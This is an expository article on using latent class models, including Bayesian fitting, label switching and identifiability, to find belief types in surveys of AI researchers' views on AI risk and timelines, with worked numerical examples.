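# Latent class models of AI researchers' beliefs about risk and timelines

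## Belief types and why averages hide them

A latent class model is a statistical method for sorting people into groups that aren't known beforehand. A researcher collects answers to a set of questions and uses the model to infer a small number of classes, each with its own typical pattern of answers. The classes are called "latent" because no one observes them directly.

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI will be and how soon it will arrive. They may fall into a few distinct belief types, which are groups of people who hold a similar combination of views, for instance that human-level AI is near and that people will probably lose control of it. A latent class is a group that a model infers from people's answers, and it may or may not correspond to a belief type.

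Averages are a poor guide to such packages of beliefs. In one invented group of 100 researchers, everyone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. In another, 20 people say 50% and 80 say zero. The mean is 10% in both groups, but nobody in the second holds that view. The median, or middle answer, separates these two groups (10% against zero) but can miss other differences. If 45 people say zero, 10 say 5% and 45 say 50%, the median is 5%, the same as if everyone had said 5%.

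Real answers are lopsided in a similar way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2% and the median 5%, because a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up. The figures are too old to show current opinion, but they matter here because they illustrate the skew.

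A chart of every individual answer would reveal a split like the invented one without a special model, but only on a single question. Suppose that half of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within ten years, and that half put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. The 50 who expect AI soon may be the same 50 who give the higher risk, or they may be the 50 who put the risk below 10%, or the two answers may be unrelated, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. The charts for the two questions would look the same in all three cases, so you would need to see each person's pair of answers to tell them apart. With ten questions of five options each, there are nearly ten million possible combinations, too many to inspect by eye.

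Averaging forecasts also mixes individual uncertainty with disagreement. Grace and colleagues turned each respondent's dates into a probability curve and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A curve can be that wide because each person is very unsure or because confident people contradict one another. Some individual forecasters are very unsure. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 poll of people attending a summit on existential risk, cited two forecasters' ranges for the arrival of superintelligence. From the 10th to the 90th percentile, Daniel Kokotajlo's range ran from 2027 to 2195 and Eli Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Both work at the AI Futures Project. Even one person's "10%" is ambiguous. Inside an AI company,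 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the figure may mainly reflect how little anyone knows about a technology without precedent.

### Who counts as an AI developer

Survey researchers define "AI developer" in different ways. Publication is a convenient test because papers list names and addresses. Grace and colleagues invited people with a recent paper at one of six leading conferences and journals. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues contacted people with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, partly because people in firms and the public sector post there too. Even so, 77% of their 4,260 respondents, who answered in June and July 2024, worked in universities or research organisations. The sample also included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only apply it.

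Employees of the firms that build advanced AI overlap only partly with published authors, since some never publish. AI safety specialists, who work on keeping advanced systems under control, overlap with both groups, but their views differ from those of both. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts on whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety average is rough, because the group had about ten people at most and came largely from a single fellowship programme, but the gap is large.

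The class shares, meaning the proportion of people in each class, depend on the population surveyed. Suppose a worried class includes 80% of safety specialists and 20% of everyone else. In a sample with 9 specialists per hundred, about 25% of respondents belong to the worried class. In a sample that is half specialists, 50% do, even though beliefs within each group are the same.

Headline figures move in the same way. The summit poll reported answers from 59 people, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median among published authors in 2023. The difference in who was surveyed probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because more than two years of AI progress lie between the surveys. Another commenter on the poll observed that people who worry about present-day harms, and who do not expect artificial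 general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) any time soon, often call themselves AI ethicists. Such people are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk.

### What surveys ask

Agree-disagree scales are the easiest data to use in a latent class model because the answers already fall into a few categories. Field used nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", each with five response options. However, some people tend to agree with nearly any statement, which can be mistaken for a belief.

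Likelihood scales offer verbal grades of probability. Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The middle option, "about even chance", stood for 41–60%. Other surveys ask for the probability itself as a number. This gives finer detail, but a latent class model in its standard form needs categories, so the researcher must cut the numbers into bands. (A sister method, latent profile analysis, treats answers as continuous numbers instead.)

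Kestin and Soares (2026) used such bands in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They adapted the extinction question from the 2023 survey for an audience at Harvard and offered seven choices, starting with "under 5%" and "5–20%" and ending with "above 95%". The bands worked well enough for that audience, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. They would have been a bad fit for the published researchers surveyed in 2023. Those researchers' median answer was 5%, so about half of them answered at or below the first boundary, and the lowest band would group someone who said 4% with someone who said one in a million.

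A probability estimate needs a defined event and a deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of "doom" that run from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many of these people gave no time frame, and that some meant extinction while others meant a lasting loss of human power. Researchers could not infer belief types from such a list because the people on it did not answer the same question.

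Questions about dates come in two main forms. Respondents give either the year by which a milestone has, say, a 50% chance of having happened, or the chance that it happens by a fixed year. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, and the choice of form shifts the answers considerably. To keep the survey short, they also showed each person only some of the questions. This doesn't harm averages, but a latent class model is fitted to each person's answers to several questions, and many of those combinations are missing here.

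Open-text questions let respondents choose the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation, while existential risk drew 3.4%. They argue that surveys built on forecasts mask the diversity of researchers' opinions. This is a fair criticism, but the 3.4% does not contradict the forecasts. A person can put a 10% chance on extinction and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is already happening. This pair of answers may be a belief type, which neither survey could have detected alone.

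### From answers to classes

An early example of turning answers into classes uses an October 1945 survey of 1,000 noncommissioned officers by the research branch of the US War Department. In *Measurement and Prediction*, Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues (1950) took four of the survey's questions: whether the Army had tried its best to look after enlisted men, whether the respondent had got a square deal, whether he would return to civilian life with a favourable attitude to the Army, and how well the Army was run. They counted each answer as favourable or not, which makes 16 possible patterns.

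A man who was favourable on one question tended to be favourable on the others. A latent class model explains this by supposing that the sample mixes two kinds of men, one well disposed to the Army and one not. Within either class, knowing a man's answer about welfare doesn't help predict his answer on the square deal, an assumption called local independence. The answers are correlated only when the classes are mixed, because a man who answers favourably on welfare is more likely to belong to the well-disposed class, whose members are more likely to answer the other questions favourably.

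To fit the model, the researcher looks for the class shares and answer profiles that best reproduce the number of men who gave each pattern of answers. A class's answer profile is the probability that a member gives each possible answer to each question. In the Army data, the well-disposed class made up about 42% of the men. The model predicted that 72 men would give four favourable answers, and 75 did.

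Each pattern then has a membership probability, the chance that a man who gave those answers belongs to a given class. The probability of belonging to the well-disposed class was 99.6% for men who gave four favourable answers, about 1% for men who gave none, and 57% for men who were favourable only about their future attitude and the running of the Army. Two people with identical answers may therefore belong to different classes, as the encyclopedia article *Latent Structure* also points out.

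The idea came from Paul Lazarsfeld, a Columbia University sociologist who advised the research branch late in the war and worked out most of the theory afterwards. In the opening chapter of Hagenaars and McCutcheon's *Applied Latent Class Analysis* (2002), the statistician Leo Goodman traces a forerunner to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1884. The models became practical to use only in the last quarter of the twentieth century, when better methods for fitting them arrived.

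Grouping AI researchers by job title is simpler than fitting a latent class model, but it only shows how university and company researchers differ on average, not how views vary within each group. Some evidence suggests that beliefs divide the field more sharply than workplaces do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7% of researchers in firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% elsewhere. The figure was 2% among those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% among those who did not. A latent class model leaves out job titles at first, and the analyst can check afterwards how each occupation is spread across the classes.

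Another alternative is to place everyone on one line from optimist to pessimist, but Grace and colleagues found that this fits badly. About 64% of their respondents gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half still gave at least a 5% probability to something as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues report that researchers who think AGI is inevitable are more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to worry about existential risk or the control of AI. This looks contradictory on a single line. These researchers might be two types, one eager and one afraid, or many of them might be both at once. Tables that compare two answers at a time cannot distinguish these explanations, but a latent class model fitted to all the answers together might.

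Lazarsfeld's theory allowed for latent classes that are successive segments of one continuum. If a fitted model returns three classes of people who are mildly, moderately and very worried about everything, a single scale describes them just as well as sorting them into types.

A Bayesian version of the model starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible class shares and answer profiles before any data are seen, and updates it using the answers. The result is a range of plausible values, for example that the worried class makes up between 15% and 35% of researchers, rather than a single estimate of 24%. With a sample as small as Field's, quite different ways of dividing researchers into classes may fit almost equally well, which a single best-fitting solution would not show. However, the prior affects the results most where data are sparsest, so a careful analyst tries several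 priors and reports whether the same classes appear under each.

### Who would use the classes

A policymaker who sees a mean risk estimate of 16% can't tell from that number alone whether the profession is in moderate agreement or a small group is alarmed while most researchers are untroubled. In the second case, the policymaker would want to hear each group's reasons before giving weight to the mean, and to have members of both groups on an advisory panel.

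People working on the disagreement itself would want to know which disputes go together. Field investigated what drives the divergence over risk and reports two clusters of linked beliefs, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Timing and control deserve separate debates if views on them are unrelated, but if those views are linked, arguing about dates alone will probably leave most of the dispute unresolved.

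Belief types would also help explain changes between surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that AI researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median barely changed. These averages are consistent with a worried class shrinking, its members lowering their estimates, or fewer of them answering the second survey.

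## The model and how it is fitted

The Army example had two classes and four questions with two possible answers each. The general model takes any number of classes $K$ and any number of questions $J$. The symbol $\pi_k$ stands for the share of class $k$, and the shares add up to one. The answer profile of class $k$ consists of the probabilities $\theta_{kj}(r)$ that a member gives answer $r$ to question $j$. If person $i$ gives the answers $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iJ}$, the probability of that set of answers is

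$$P(y_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta_{kj}(y_{ij})$$

The product on the right multiplies the probabilities of the person's answers within one class, which is correct only under local independence. The formula weights each product by the class share and adds up the results, because nobody knows which class the person belongs to. Multiplying $P(y_i)$ over all respondents gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of survey answers for given shares and profiles. An analyst fits the model by looking for shares and profiles that make the likelihood high. In the Bayesian version, the analyst instead works out how plausible each combination is.

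The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with the number of classes and questions. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) fitted this formula to nine questions about AI from a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in August 2024. Six of the questions had five answer options and three had three. Because the probabilities for each question add up to one, each class has four free probabilities for a five-option question and two for a three-option question, which makes 6 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 30. The model they kept had four classes and therefore three free class shares, so they had to estimate 4 × 30 + 3 = 123 quantities. Their sample of 5,255 respondents could support this, but many surveys of AI experts are far smaller.

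### A worked example

A hypothetical survey asks three yes-no questions: whether human-level AI will arrive within ten years, whether people might lose control of it, and whether governments should slow its development. In a two-class model of the answers, the first class has a share of 0.3, and its members say yes to the three questions with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The second class has a share of 0.7, and its members say yes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

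Someone answers yes, yes, no. In the first class, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, where 0.3 is the probability of a "no" to the third question. In the second class it is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054. Multiplying by the class shares gives 0.0648 and 0.0378, which add up to 0.1026, so about 10% of the population would answer in this way. The membership probability for the first class is its part of the total, 0.0648 / 0.1026 = 0.63. In symbols,

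$$P(\text{class } k \mid y_i) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{kj}(y_{ij})}{\sum_h \pi_h \prod_j \theta_{hj}(y_{ij})}$$

where $h$ runs over all the classes. The answers are four times as likely in the first class as in the second, but the second class is more than twice as large, which brings the odds down to about 1.7 to 1. For someone who says yes three times, the two parts are 0.1512 and 0.0042, and the membership probability is 0.97.

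| Answers | Proportion of the population | Membership probability, first class |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| yes, no, yes | 4.8% | 0.79 |
| yes, yes, no | 10.3% | 0.63 |
| no, yes, yes | 3.4% | 0.50 |
| yes, no, no | 10.4% | 0.16 |
| no, no, yes | 4.3% | 0.10 |
| no, yes, no | 15.8% | 0.05 |
| no, no, no | 35.5% | 0.005 |

Three of these patterns contain two yeses, but their membership probabilities range from 0.50 to 0.79. A "yes" to the third question is seven times as likely in the first class as in the second, while a "yes" to the second question is less than three times as likely. Counting each person's yes answers would lose this information.

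The calculation also shows why local independence matters. A "yes" to the first question alone gives a membership probability of 0.66. If the survey asked the same question again in slightly different words, nearly everyone would repeat their answer, but the formula would count the second "yes" as new evidence and raise the probability to 0.90. Rafe and colleagues checked all 36 pairs of their questions and found that 26 were still related within classes. They accept this result because they attribute it to the questions' shared answer format. They may well be right about the cause, but the double counting remains, so their membership probabilities are probably too close to 0 or 1.

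### Unanswered questions

People skip questions, and some surveys don't show everyone every question. The analyst leaves an unanswered question out of the product in the formula. If someone says yes to the first two questions and leaves the third blank, the first class contributes 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216 and the second 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042, so the probability that the person belongs to the first class is 0.84. This requires no guess about the missing answer. The person would have said either yes or no, so the probability of "yes, yes, blank" is the sum of the probabilities of the two complete patterns. In the table these are 15.5% and 10.3%, which add up to 25.8%, or 0.216 + 0.042.

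The shortcut is valid if the answers are "missing at random". This means that, among people who gave the same answers to the other questions, those who would have said yes are as likely to leave a blank as those who would have said no. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Missing Data* lists this as an assumption of the model and advises researchers to check it. They can do so only partly, because a full check would need the missing answers.

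In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, many respondents saw a random selection of the questions. The resulting blanks lose information but are otherwise harmless. Deliberate skipping is more worrying. Suppose that half of the people who would say yes to slowing development skip the question, perhaps because they work for an AI company, and that everyone who would say no answers it. Every blank then comes from someone who would have said yes, so the correct membership probability for "yes, yes, blank" is 0.97, not 0.84. The answer profile is also distorted, because only about 54% of the members of the first class who answer say yes, although the true figure is 70%. One remedy is to treat "saw the question but didn't answer" as a separate answer option, so that classes can differ in how often their members skip.

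Some software drops respondents with missing answers. The free R package that Linzer and Lewis describe in *poLCA* does this by default, although R Documentation's *poLCA* lists an option to keep them. Rafe and colleagues also dropped these respondents, but lost only 155 of 5,410 people. In a survey that shows each person a random subset of the questions, the same default could delete nearly the whole sample.

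### Priors on shares and profiles

The usual starting distribution for the class shares, and for each set of answer probabilities, is the Dirichlet prior. For the shares, its density is

$$p(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^{a_k - 1}$$

where the analyst chooses the positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The average share of class $k$ under this prior is $a_k$ divided by the sum of all the $a$'s. If every $a_k$ equals 1, all possible splits of the population are equally plausible. Larger equal values favour an even split, and values below 1 favour lopsided splits in which some classes are almost empty.

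The Dirichlet prior is popular because updating it only takes addition. If the classes of all respondents were known, with $n_k$ people in class $k$, the updated distribution would be another Dirichlet with the numbers $a_k + n_k$. The $a$'s act like imaginary respondents added to the real ones. The priors on answer profiles work the same way. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) describes the normal practice for surveys of giving every possible answer to a question the same starting number. With a starting number of 1 and five answer options, the prior adds five imaginary people to each class for each question, one per answer.

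### The Gibbs sampler

If the analyst knew everyone's class, estimating the shares and profiles would be a matter of counting. If the shares and profiles were known, the membership formula would give each person's probable class. The difficulty is that both are unknown. A Gibbs sampler deals with this by alternating between them, each time treating the latest guess about one as if it were true. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection* (2025) sets out the draws for questions with several answer options, following a method that the statisticians Garrett and Zeger published in 2000. Starting from arbitrary shares and profiles, the program repeats these steps:

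1. **Draw memberships.** For each person, calculate the membership probabilities from the current shares and profiles, and pick a class at random with those probabilities. Someone with a membership probability of 0.63 goes into the first class in 63% of such draws and into the second in the rest.
2. **Draw shares.** Count the people now in each class, add the counts to the prior numbers, and draw a new set of shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.
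3. **Draw profiles.** For each class and question, count how many current members gave each answer, add the prior numbers, and draw new answer probabilities from that Dirichlet distribution.
4. **Store the values** and return to the first step.

Suppose a survey has 100 respondents, all the prior numbers are 1, and the first step puts 28 people in the first class and 72 in the second. The program then draws the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with the numbers 29 and 73, so the first class's share averages 29/102, or 28%. If 24 of the 28 said yes to the first question, the program draws that class's new "yes" probability from a Dirichlet distribution with the numbers 25 and 5, which gives an average of 0.83. The actual draws vary around these averages, and this variation carries the uncertainty from one round to the next.

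After enough rounds, the stored values follow the posterior distribution, which combines the prior and the data. An analyst can sort the stored shares of the worried class and report the range that contains the middle 95%. Averaging a person's membership probability over all the rounds accounts for uncertainty about the shares and profiles, which the hand calculation above treated as known.

The number of rounds needed depends on the data. The earliest rounds still reflect the arbitrary starting values, so the analyst discards them. Each round builds on the one before, so neighbouring rounds are similar, and a thousand of them may hold only as much information as a hundred independent draws. White and Murphy (2014), in *BayesLCA*, ran a three-class model on records of six symptoms in 240 patients with early-onset Alzheimer's disease. A standard diagnostic suggested that one answer probability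 needed about 48,000 rounds, so they raised the run from 5,000 to 50,000. They also tried variational Bayes, a faster approximation, which understated the uncertainty. Its standard deviations for the smallest class were 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 from the Gibbs sampler.

Bayesian models of this family have found belief types in survey answers outside AI. Munro and Ng (2019), in *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses*, applied one to the Michigan survey of US consumers and found information in the answers that is missing from the official index of consumer sentiment. They also fitted a model for repeated surveys, in which the answers follow a pattern over time. The simple Dirichlet updates don't suit that model, so Munro and Ng used a different algorithm.

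### Label switching

The class numbers are arbitrary. Swapping the labels "class 1" and "class 2", along with the classes' shares and profiles, leaves the likelihood unchanged. Four classes can be numbered in 24 ways, all equally plausible under a prior that treats the classes alike. A long run of the Gibbs sampler can drift from one numbering to another, which statisticians call label switching. This happened within 5,000 rounds in White and Murphy's first run on the Alzheimer's data.

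Label switching makes simple averages useless. If a sampler spends half its time in each numbering of the worked example, the average share is 0.5 for both classes and the average "yes" probability on the first question is 0.55 for both, although neither class has these values. Stephens (2000) warns in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* that averaging the draws this way often produces nonsense. Results that don't depend on the numbering, such as the probability that two particular respondents belong to the same class, are unaffected.

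One remedy is to fix an order, for instance by always calling the smallest class "class 1", but this works when the class sizes are far apart and fails when they are close. If two classes with very different views make up about 30% and 33% of researchers, the order of their sizes will reverse in many draws while their profiles stay the same, so sorting by size will mix the profiles up. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, writes that a constraint of this kind rarely separates the possible numberings properly.

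Stephens's own solution is to renumber the classes in each draw after the run, so that the draws agree as closely as possible on which people belong to which class. Each draw has a table of membership probabilities, with a row for each person and a column for each class. The algorithm averages these tables over all draws. Then, for each draw, it finds the column order that brings the table closest to the average, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It recalculates the average from the reordered tables and repeats these steps until reordering brings the tables no closer to the average.

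Papastamoulis rates the method as very good at finding the right numbering, but it has to store every table. That means about 111 million numbers for 10,000 draws, four classes and a sample the size of the one Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. Methods that need less storage compare only the drawn memberships. White and Murphy's package takes the first stored draw as a reference and renumbers the classes in each later draw so that as many people as possible keep their class from the reference.

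Stopping the sampler from switching between class numberings is not enough. As Papastamoulis explains, a sampler that has explored the whole posterior distribution must have visited all the numberings, so one that never switches has explored only part of it. That does no harm if the unexplored parts are just renumbered copies, but the sampler may also have missed a different way of dividing the respondents. Renumbering doesn't help when the classes themselves differ between draws. If the third class is "eager and afraid" in some draws and "mildly worried" in others, the algorithm will match them anyway, and the average profile will describe neither.

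### Answers that come in order

The model described so far treats the five options of an agree-disagree scale as unrelated labels. Swapping the codes for "agree" and "strongly disagree" throughout the data would not change the fit. The poLCA software works this way, according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a help page for Winsteps, another statistics program. Rafe and colleagues also gave each level of concern its own probability. If risk estimates are cut into bands, the model treats "under 5%" as no closer to "5–20%" than to "above 95%".

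The ordinal variant of the model puts the order back. It supposes that behind each answer lies a position on a continuous line that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Four thresholds cut the line into five segments, and the person gives the answer that corresponds to the segment they are in. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 5, the probability that a member of class $k$ gives answer $r$ or a lower one is

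$$P(y_{ij} \le r \mid \text{class } k) = F(\tau_{jr} - \mu_{kj}), \qquad \tau_{j1} < \tau_{j2} < \tau_{j3} < \tau_{j4}$$

Here $\tau_{jr}$ is the threshold above answer $r$ on question $j$, and it is the same for all classes. $\mu_{kj}$ is the centre of class $k$ on question $j$, and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The model is called "cumulative" because it gives the probability of answer $r$ or any lower answer. Subtracting neighbouring cumulative probabilities gives the probability of each answer.

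With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a member of a class centred at 1 would choose the five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with probabilities of about 0.08, 0.11, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.38. For a class centred at −1, the probabilities would be the same in reverse order. Moving the centre shifts the whole distribution up or down the scale, so every answer helps to estimate the centre.

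The ordinal variant has far fewer quantities to estimate. For nine five-option statements like Field's and four classes, the unordered model has 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 answer probabilities and three class shares, 147 in all. In the ordinal variant, each statement has four thresholds and three free centres (the fourth can be set to zero, since only distances matter), which makes 66 with the shares. That is still a lot to estimate from Field's 111 respondents. Ignoring the order therefore makes the estimates less precise, especially in small samples. It can also produce a class that reflects only a chance excess of "agree" answers, which the ordinal variant would have smoothed over.

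The ordinal variant can't describe a class in which half the members strongly agree and half strongly disagree when other classes cluster in the middle of the same scale, because the divided class has no single centre. It also can't describe a class of people who simply prefer the end points of the scale, unless the thresholds vary between people, as they do in some models of response style. It makes sense to fit both the ordinal and unordered versions to a survey of AI researchers. If a class appears only in the unordered version, the analyst should look at its profile before naming it.

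The ordinal variant takes extra steps to fit because the Dirichlet update no longer applies to the profiles. The sampler can instead draw each person's unseen position on the line, within the segment that matches their answer, and then estimate the centres from those positions as if they were ordinary measurements. *Do financial regulators act in the public's interest?* (2022) uses a Gibbs sampler with unseen continuous variables of this sort to fit an ordinal latent class model to regulators' responses to banking crises.

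### Comparing the classes on other facts

Researchers may want to know whether class membership is related to some other fact about the respondents, for instance whether company staff are more common in the worried class. Many fit the model, assign each person to the most probable class, and then cross-tabulate the assigned classes with that fact. The cross-tabulation treats the assigned classes as known, but in the worked example someone who answers yes, yes, no is assigned to the first class despite a 37% chance of belonging to the second. Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars (2004), in *Estimating Latent Structure Models with Categorical Variables*, analysed the resulting bias and proposed a correction.

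The bias nearly always makes the classes look more alike than they are. *StepMix* (2023), which introduces a Python package for such models, explains that this happens because each assigned class contains some members of the other classes.

Suppose that 60% of the first class in the worked example work for companies, against 20% of the second. Assigning everyone to their more probable class, and those with the tied pattern to the second, produces a first group in which only 83% belong to the first class and a second group in which about 7% do. Company staff then make up 53% of the first group and 23% of the second, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 30.

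The correction runs this calculation backwards. Write $a$ and $b$ for the true proportions of company staff in the two classes. The analyst knows the make-up of each group from the membership probabilities, which gives two equations:

$$0.83a + 0.17b = 0.532, \qquad 0.067a + 0.933b = 0.227$$

Their solution is $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. Statisticians call this the BCH method, after Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars. In small samples it can return impossible values, such as a negative percentage. *Latent Class Modeling with Covariates* (Vermunt, 2010) offers two improved versions of the three-stage approach. One treats the assigned class as an imperfect measurement of the true class, with known error rates, and estimates the association by maximum likelihood. StepMix and the R package in *tseLCA Workflow* each include both kinds of correction.

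Both corrections assume that company staff answer the questions the same way as everyone else in their true class. If company staff in the worried class avoid saying that development should slow down, the model will misclassify them more often than university researchers in that class, and neither correction will fix this. The usual methods also apply one set of error rates to everybody, although people who skipped questions are harder to classify.

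The correction matters more when the answers separate the classes less clearly. In the study by Rafe and colleagues, about 89% of assignments were right on average. The study compared the classes' opinions about road safety, mostly on three-point scales, and leaving out the correction shrank the differences between classes by at most 0.064 points. The differences shrink much more with three or four questions and overlapping classes, as in the invented survey.

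A Gibbs sampler doesn't solve the problem by itself. Comparing the randomly drawn memberships in each round and averaging the results accounts for the uncertainty about each person. In the worked example, however, the proportions of company staff would then be about 51% and 24%, a smaller gap than simple assignment gives, because the memberships are drawn without using information about where each person works.

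The fully Bayesian approach is to include the outside variable in the model, for example by letting the class shares differ between company staff and others. But Asparouhov and Muthén (2020) caution in *Auxiliary Variables in Mixture Modeling* that the classes can shift when outside variables enter the model, because the original questions are no longer all that defines them. A "belief type" that partly reflects the respondent's employer cannot be used to test whether employer and beliefs are related. A sensible check is to fit the model with and without the employer and see whether the answer profiles stay the same.

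### Maximum likelihood and small samples

The poLCA software doesn't use priors. It searches for the single set of shares and profiles with the highest likelihood, mainly by expectation-maximisation (EM). Like the Gibbs sampler, EM alternates between updating memberships and parameters, but without random draws. It gives each person fractional membership, such as 0.63 in the first class and 0.37 in the second, then recalculates the shares and profiles from these fractions. It repeats both steps until the values settle. White and Murphy note that EM with flat priors is equivalent to maximum likelihood, so fitting with and without priors involves mostly the same calculations.

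EM climbs to a peak of the likelihood but is not guaranteed to find the highest one, as Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017) stress in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition*. White and Murphy ran it from five random starts on the Alzheimer's data and reached three different peaks, each describing the patients differently. Running the program many times from different starts guards against this. Rafe and colleagues used 500 random starts, and repeating the analysis with anything from 50 to 1,000 led to the same peak. poLCA uses a single start by default, which a user could easily leave unchanged.

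With a large sample and distinct classes, the choice between the methods hardly matters. White and Murphy simulated 500 people from two well-separated classes and fitted the model first with flat priors and then with priors that leaned towards the true values. The estimated share of the larger class was 65.1% both times. (The true share was 60%, so chance in the sample mattered far more than the prior.)

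In small samples, EM and the Gibbs sampler give different measures of uncertainty. White and Murphy's third class contained about 2% of 240 patients, or five or six people. EM estimated the probability of hallucinations in this class as zero. To measure the uncertainty, White and Murphy refitted the model to 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The estimate was zero every time, so its standard deviation was also zero. That figure understates the uncertainty, because the estimate rests on so few patients. The Gibbs sampler gave the same probability a standard deviation of 0.23, not far below the 0.29 of a flat distribution. The data therefore held very little information about the third class, and White and Murphy took this as a hint that three classes were too many.

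If none of the ten members of a class chose "strongly agree" on some statement, maximum likelihood sets the probability of that answer in the class to exactly zero. Anyone who strongly agrees then has no chance of belonging to the class, however well their other answers fit. A Dirichlet prior prevents this, but in a class this small, the analyst's choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. For a statement with five options, a starting number of 1 per option gives "strongly agree" an average probability of 1/15, or about 7%. A starting number of 0.1 gives about 1%, and a starting number of 5 gives about 14%. In a class of 1,000 people where no one chose that answer, all three would give less than half a percent. Field's survey had at most ten safety researchers, so the profile of a class made up mainly of them would depend heavily on the prior.

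Simulations don't clearly favor one estimation method in small samples. Lyrvall (2025), a doctoral thesis on latent class models for people in groups such as countries, reports that Bayesian estimation did better than the standard method when samples were small, but describes the work as unfinished. *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021) tested a restricted kind of latent class model that psychologists use to score tests. It found that maximum likelihood pushed estimates to 0 or 1, while some Bayesian posteriors were very wide or had several peaks, and it warns that both methods may perform poorly. The Bayesian failure is easier to notice, because an analyst who plots the draws will see several peaks, whereas a false zero looks like a precise result.

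Some researchers may make the choice based on the software available. White and Murphy's package only accepts questions with two possible answers, so its users would have to reduce a five-point scale to "agree" and "don't agree" and lose the difference between mild and strong views. The poLCA package is quick and accepts any number of answers, but it doesn't support priors or ordinal models. An analyst who wants priors and an ordinal model can write the model in a general Bayesian program such as Stan. Stan can't draw class memberships directly, so the user has to write the likelihood as a sum over the classes and calculate the membership probabilities afterwards.

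## When classes can be recovered: proofs and simulations

A Gibbs sampler returns class shares and answer profiles for almost any survey, including surveys with too few questions to determine them. A latent class model is identifiable if the exact probabilities of all the answer patterns determine a single set of shares and profiles, apart from how the classes are numbered. A larger sample only brings the observed frequencies closer to those probabilities, so it can't make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

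### Counting unknowns

Three yes-no questions have eight answer patterns. The probabilities of the patterns add up to one, so even a perfect survey supplies only seven independent numbers. A two-class model has one free class share and six "yes" probabilities, or seven unknowns in total. A three-class model has two free class shares and nine "yes" probabilities, and seven numbers can't determine 11 unknowns. Applied researchers use this count as a first check. *Measuring stability and change in response patterns*, which fits latent class models to questionnaires from a randomised trial, requires fewer unknowns than answer patterns.

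Having fewer unknowns than independent pattern probabilities doesn't guarantee that a model's classes can be recovered. Four yes-no questions give 15 independent pattern probabilities, and a three-class model has 14 unknowns. But Leo Goodman found that varying those unknowns can change the pattern probabilities in only 13 independent directions. Some changes to the class shares and profiles therefore cancel out exactly, so infinitely many three-class descriptions fit equally well.

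Recovering belief classes requires at least three questions, however many answer options each has. Suppose a survey asked only for a risk estimate and a date for human-level AI, each in five bands. The answers would give 24 independent proportions for estimating the 17 unknowns of a two-class model, but many different pairs of classes would produce the same table of answers.

A general condition comes from Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. Divide the questions into three groups, and treat each group as one big question whose possible answers are all the combinations of answers within it. If the big questions have $\kappa_1$, $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_3$ possible answers, a model with $K$ classes is identifiable when

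$$\min(K, \kappa_1) + \min(K, \kappa_2) + \min(K, \kappa_3) \ge 2K + 2$$

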